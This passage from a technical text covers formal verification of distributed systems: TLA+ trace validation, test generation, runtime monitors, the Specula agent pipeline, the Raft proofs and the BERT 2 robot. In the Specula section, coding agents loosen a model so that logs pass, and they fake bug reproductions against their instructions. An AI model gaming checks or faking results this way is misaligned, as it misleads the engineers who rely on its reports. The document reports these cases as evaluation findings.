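Their main example is two-phase commit, in which a coordinator may commit a transaction only after every worker has reported that it is ready. A worker that gets no reply in time sends its report again. Suppose there are two workers, A and B, and the programmer makes the coordinator count reports instead of recording who sent them:

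| Line | Logged step | Ready workers in the specification | Counter in the code | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reports that it is ready | None | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | The coordinator receives A's report | A | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | The coordinator receives A's report again | A | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | The coordinator commits | A | 2 | No |

In the specification, line 3 is harmless because adding A to the set again changes nothing. Line 4 requires both workers to be in the set, but B has never reported. The code commits anyway because its counter has reached 2. If every reply arrives in time, no worker reports twice and the code works, so ordinary tests could easily miss this bug.

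A's second report is not in the log because resending a message changes nothing in this specification. If the code logged it as another "A reports that it is ready", TLC would reject that line because A is already ready. The mistake would be in the logging, and the code that resends the report would still be correct.

Logs can leave out details, such as large or encrypted data, but TLC then tries every value that fits, which makes the search larger. With eight workers, a complete log of 33 lines took 35 states to check, while one with only the names of the steps took about 22,000. Following one possible run to its end before trying another reduced the larger search to 695 states.

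An incomplete log may also pass when it should fail. Suppose the code logs A's second report as a new step but never logs the workers' names. TLC can then match the second report to B, so the premature commit passes.

Even a complete log covers only one run, and a finite log can't show that a liveness property fails. Trace validation also can't detect a specification that allows too much, since a specification that allowed every step would accept every log. The specification therefore also has to pass property checks.

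Trace validation found mismatches in every case study by Cirstea and colleagues. The largest case study was the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which underlies some of Microsoft's cloud services and whose specification was newer than its code. Kuppe's *Validating System Executions With The TLAPlus Tools* reports that logs from about 15 tests revealed several errors in the specification. After the team corrected these, model checking found serious safety violations, and new tests confirmed them in the code. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that CCF's engineers later applied trace validation to a second specification in about one engineer-week.

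### Generating tests from the model

Trace validation can only check runs that happen to occur. In specification-based testing, engineers use the model to choose the runs. For a buyer in the repaired agora, they could proceed as follows:

1. They pick a situation worth testing, such as a buyer accepting one offer while another is still open.
2. They ask the model checker to confirm that this never happens. The counterexample is a run that reaches the situation.
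3. They fill in what the model leaves out, such as prices and delays.
4. They run the real buyer against a test program that plays both sellers and makes the two offers.
5. They compare the buyer's replies with those the specification allows.

If the buyer accepts one lamp and leaves without answering the other seller, the test fails. If it rejects both offers, it has done nothing wrong, but the test hasn't reached the intended situation and the tester has to run it again. Agents often cause such reruns because the tester can control an agent's surroundings but not its choices.

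These tests also miss anything the model leaves out. If every message in the model is well formed, no test will send the buyer a garbled price. And each test usually covers only one of the many orders in which the agents could act.

### Monitoring the running system

A runtime monitor checks a system against its specification while the system runs. In the repaired agora, it would keep the set of sellers with open offers and update it after each message. When a buyer accepted an offer from seller *S*, the monitor would check whether *S* was in the set and, if not, report or block the message.

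In *Runtime Protocol Refinement Checking for Distributed Protocol Implementations*, Ding, Wang and colleagues describe a checker that notifies a system's operators when its behaviour reveals a bug. In *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, Couvrat (2026) describes a tool at the software company Datadog that compares live behaviour with TLA+ specifications. The tool found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. TraceFix's monitor instead blocks forbidden requests.

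A monitor that only reports violations may be too late, because the seller may already have shipped the lamp twice. Blocking the message prevents this, but the blocked agent may then wait forever for a reply, so designers should include blocked messages in the model. A monitor also misses any step it can't observe. If two sellers share a warehouse and each has its own monitor, neither monitor can detect that both have sold the same lamp. A monitor can enforce a liveness requirement only if the requirement has a deadline.

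### How Specula checks existing code

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe how their coding agents model existing code, add the logging and look for bugs:

1. The agents read the code, its documentation, tests and past bug reports. They write invariants and cite evidence for each one.
2. They write a TLA+ model that keeps the details those invariants depend on, and record which part of the code each step comes from.
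3. They add logging to the code, run it and validate the logs. If a log fails, they repair the model or the logging.
4. They derive smaller models for risky scenarios, for example by leaving out crashes, and search them with TLC.
5. For each violation, they write a test that tries to make the real code go through the same events, mostly by adding delays.

An agent can make a log pass in the third step by loosening the model. When working on the Raft code in Kudu, a data store, an agent changed the model to let a server overwrite the end of its stored record with whatever arrived, so a delayed message could erase entries that were supposed to be permanent. The log passed, but TLC then found that the model violated an invariant. In the correct repair, the server overwrites only entries that conflict with the new ones.

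On five systems, including MongoDB, Specula found 62 bugs, while Claude Code alone found 2 and Claude Code with standard TLA+ tools found 3. All three used Claude Opus 4.8. But Specula's average cost was $29 to $168, depending on the system, compared with about $2 to $16 for the simpler agents. Some of the difference in bugs found may therefore come from Specula's greater effort, though the difference seems too large for effort to explain all of it.

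In all, Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68. One was a deadlock in libgomp, a library for running parallel programs, where a thread could wake up and go back to sleep while work was still waiting. The bug resembled the Remote Agent's lost signal and had been in the code for at least five years.

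Cheng and colleagues report no false positives with Opus 4.8, because a test reproduced every bug they counted. Reproducing a bug shows that the behaviour is real, though developers may not always consider it a bug. With a weaker language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six cases the agents faked a reproduction by putting the running system directly into an illegal state, which their instructions forbade. Even with the stronger model, Specula can miss a bug if the agents leave the relevant behaviour out of the model or don't think of the invariant. Less than 1% of its invariants concerned liveness, although it also searched for deadlocks.

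### Two Raft libraries

Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026) describes the company's own attempt to go further and prove properties of two production Raft libraries, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp. Claude Fable 5.2 derived TLA+ models from the code, while people chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The team then alternated between model checking, attempting proofs and checking logs from test runs against the models. Each of these exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models, and the team kept fixing these problems until the proofs succeeded and every test run conformed to the models.

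The proofs establish Raft's core safety properties, for example that no two computers lead the group in the same term. They apply only to the features in the models, and to the designs with Antithesis's fixes and workarounds. They cover every run of those models, but the evidence that the code matches the models comes from a limited number of test runs. Antithesis sells the testing software it used, so independent repetition would be valuable, and its published models and proofs make that possible.

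Specula and the Raft work concern distributed software, not agents that pursue goals. Their methods apply most directly to the ordinary code around agents, such as locks, message queues and the program that starts and stops the agents. Boris Cherny found race conditions in this kind of code when he checked Anthropic's agent toolkit. Engineers can also log the messages and tool calls of language-model agents and check them against a protocol.

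Reproducing a run is harder with language-model agents, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently. A test can replay recorded answers, but then it tests only the surrounding code. Old logs are also weak evidence once a team switches to a new language model. Monitoring the live system is therefore probably more important for these agents than for a Raft library.

### A robot that hands things over

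*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares a model, a simulation and a physical experiment. The robot, BERT 2, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a part, holds it out, and lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. At least 95% of handovers should succeed in a factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

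The researchers first built a model in PRISM, assuming that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The model predicted that almost every handover would succeed, but it did not account for the robot dropping the part. In the first simulation, which ran the robot's real control code, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded because the robot often dropped the part. When the researchers tested the real robot's grip, the robot dropped the part in only 3 of 100 attempts, so drops were too frequent in the simulation.

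Ten volunteers then made ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the part twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times, and misjudged the position of the hand three times. The researchers adjusted the simulation to match these rates, and 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

Putting the measured sensor errors into the model changed almost nothing. The model let the sensors keep trying for up to 100 seconds, so one bad reading hardly mattered, whereas the researchers had measured failures per handover. They fixed this and then added the other causes of failure one at a time:

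| Version of the model | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Measured sensor errors, repeated readings | Almost 100% |
| One reading per handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped parts added | 88.2% |
| Software crash added | 88.0% |

The last figure is simply the product of the chances of avoiding each failure:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

Webster and colleagues say that this agreement increases confidence in the result. But the first three rates came from the same 100 handovers that the model was supposed to match, so its result was almost certain to agree. The refitted swarm model had the same weakness. The experiment alone suggests that the robot meets the laboratory requirement and misses the factory one, since 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 80% to 94%.

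The comparison was more valuable for the faults it exposed. The software crash occurred once in 500 simulated handovers and never in the experiment. The robot also broke a rule about starting at restricted speed in 20 of 98 real tests and 63 of 500 simulated ones. The PRISM model didn't include speed. Another rule limited the speed of the robot's hand within 10 cm of a person. The simulation never tested this rule because the hand never came that close to a person, but the robot obeyed it in all 90 real tests that covered it. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2025) applies the same approach to a swarm that works in a public cloakroom.

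### Finding the source of a mismatch

A mismatch doesn't show whether the code, the model or the requirement is wrong. Engineers can usually find out by working through these steps:

1. **Check the log.** They find the first line that doesn't match and confirm that the code really did what the line records. In a distributed algorithm that Cirstea and colleagues tested, the code logged sending and receiving a token as two steps, while the specification had only one.
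2. **Add the forbidden step to the model.** If the code really took the step, they allow it in the model and check the properties again. If "no commit before every worker is ready" now fails, the code is probably wrong. If every property still passes, the specification may be too strict. In the token algorithm, for example, it forbade a computer from sending an ordinary message to itself, although the code did so.
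3. **Reproduce the model's violations.** If the model violates a property and the code doesn't seem to, they try to force the code through the same steps. If they can't, they look for a condition in the code that the model lacks. Failing to reproduce a run doesn't prove that it is impossible, because the timing may just be hard to arrange.
4. **Ask whether anyone minds.** If the violation is real but seems harmless, the requirement may be wrong. MongoDB can report data as committed before saving it to disk, which violates a standard Raft rule, but its developers chose this to make writing faster.

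It also helps to compare how each check expresses the requirement. BERT 2 is supposed to hand over the part if the person is ready. All 446 simulated tests of this requirement passed, but 10 of 98 laboratory tests failed. The simulation counted a person as ready when the sensors indicated it, so it tested only whether the robot acted correctly on its sensor readings. In the laboratory, researchers judged readiness by watching the person.

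A failed check doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. Of the mistakes that Specula's agents corrected while making models match code, 60.5% were in the model, 22.2% in the logging and 17.3% in the invariants. Slightly less than half of the violations that reached a reproduction attempt were real bugs.

The checking tool is occasionally wrong. Konnov (2026) reports in *Who checks the model checkers?* that in early 2026 developers were still finding serious bugs in TLC and Apalache, a symbolic checker for TLA+. If a result still makes no sense after these steps, engineers can run the same model through a second checker.
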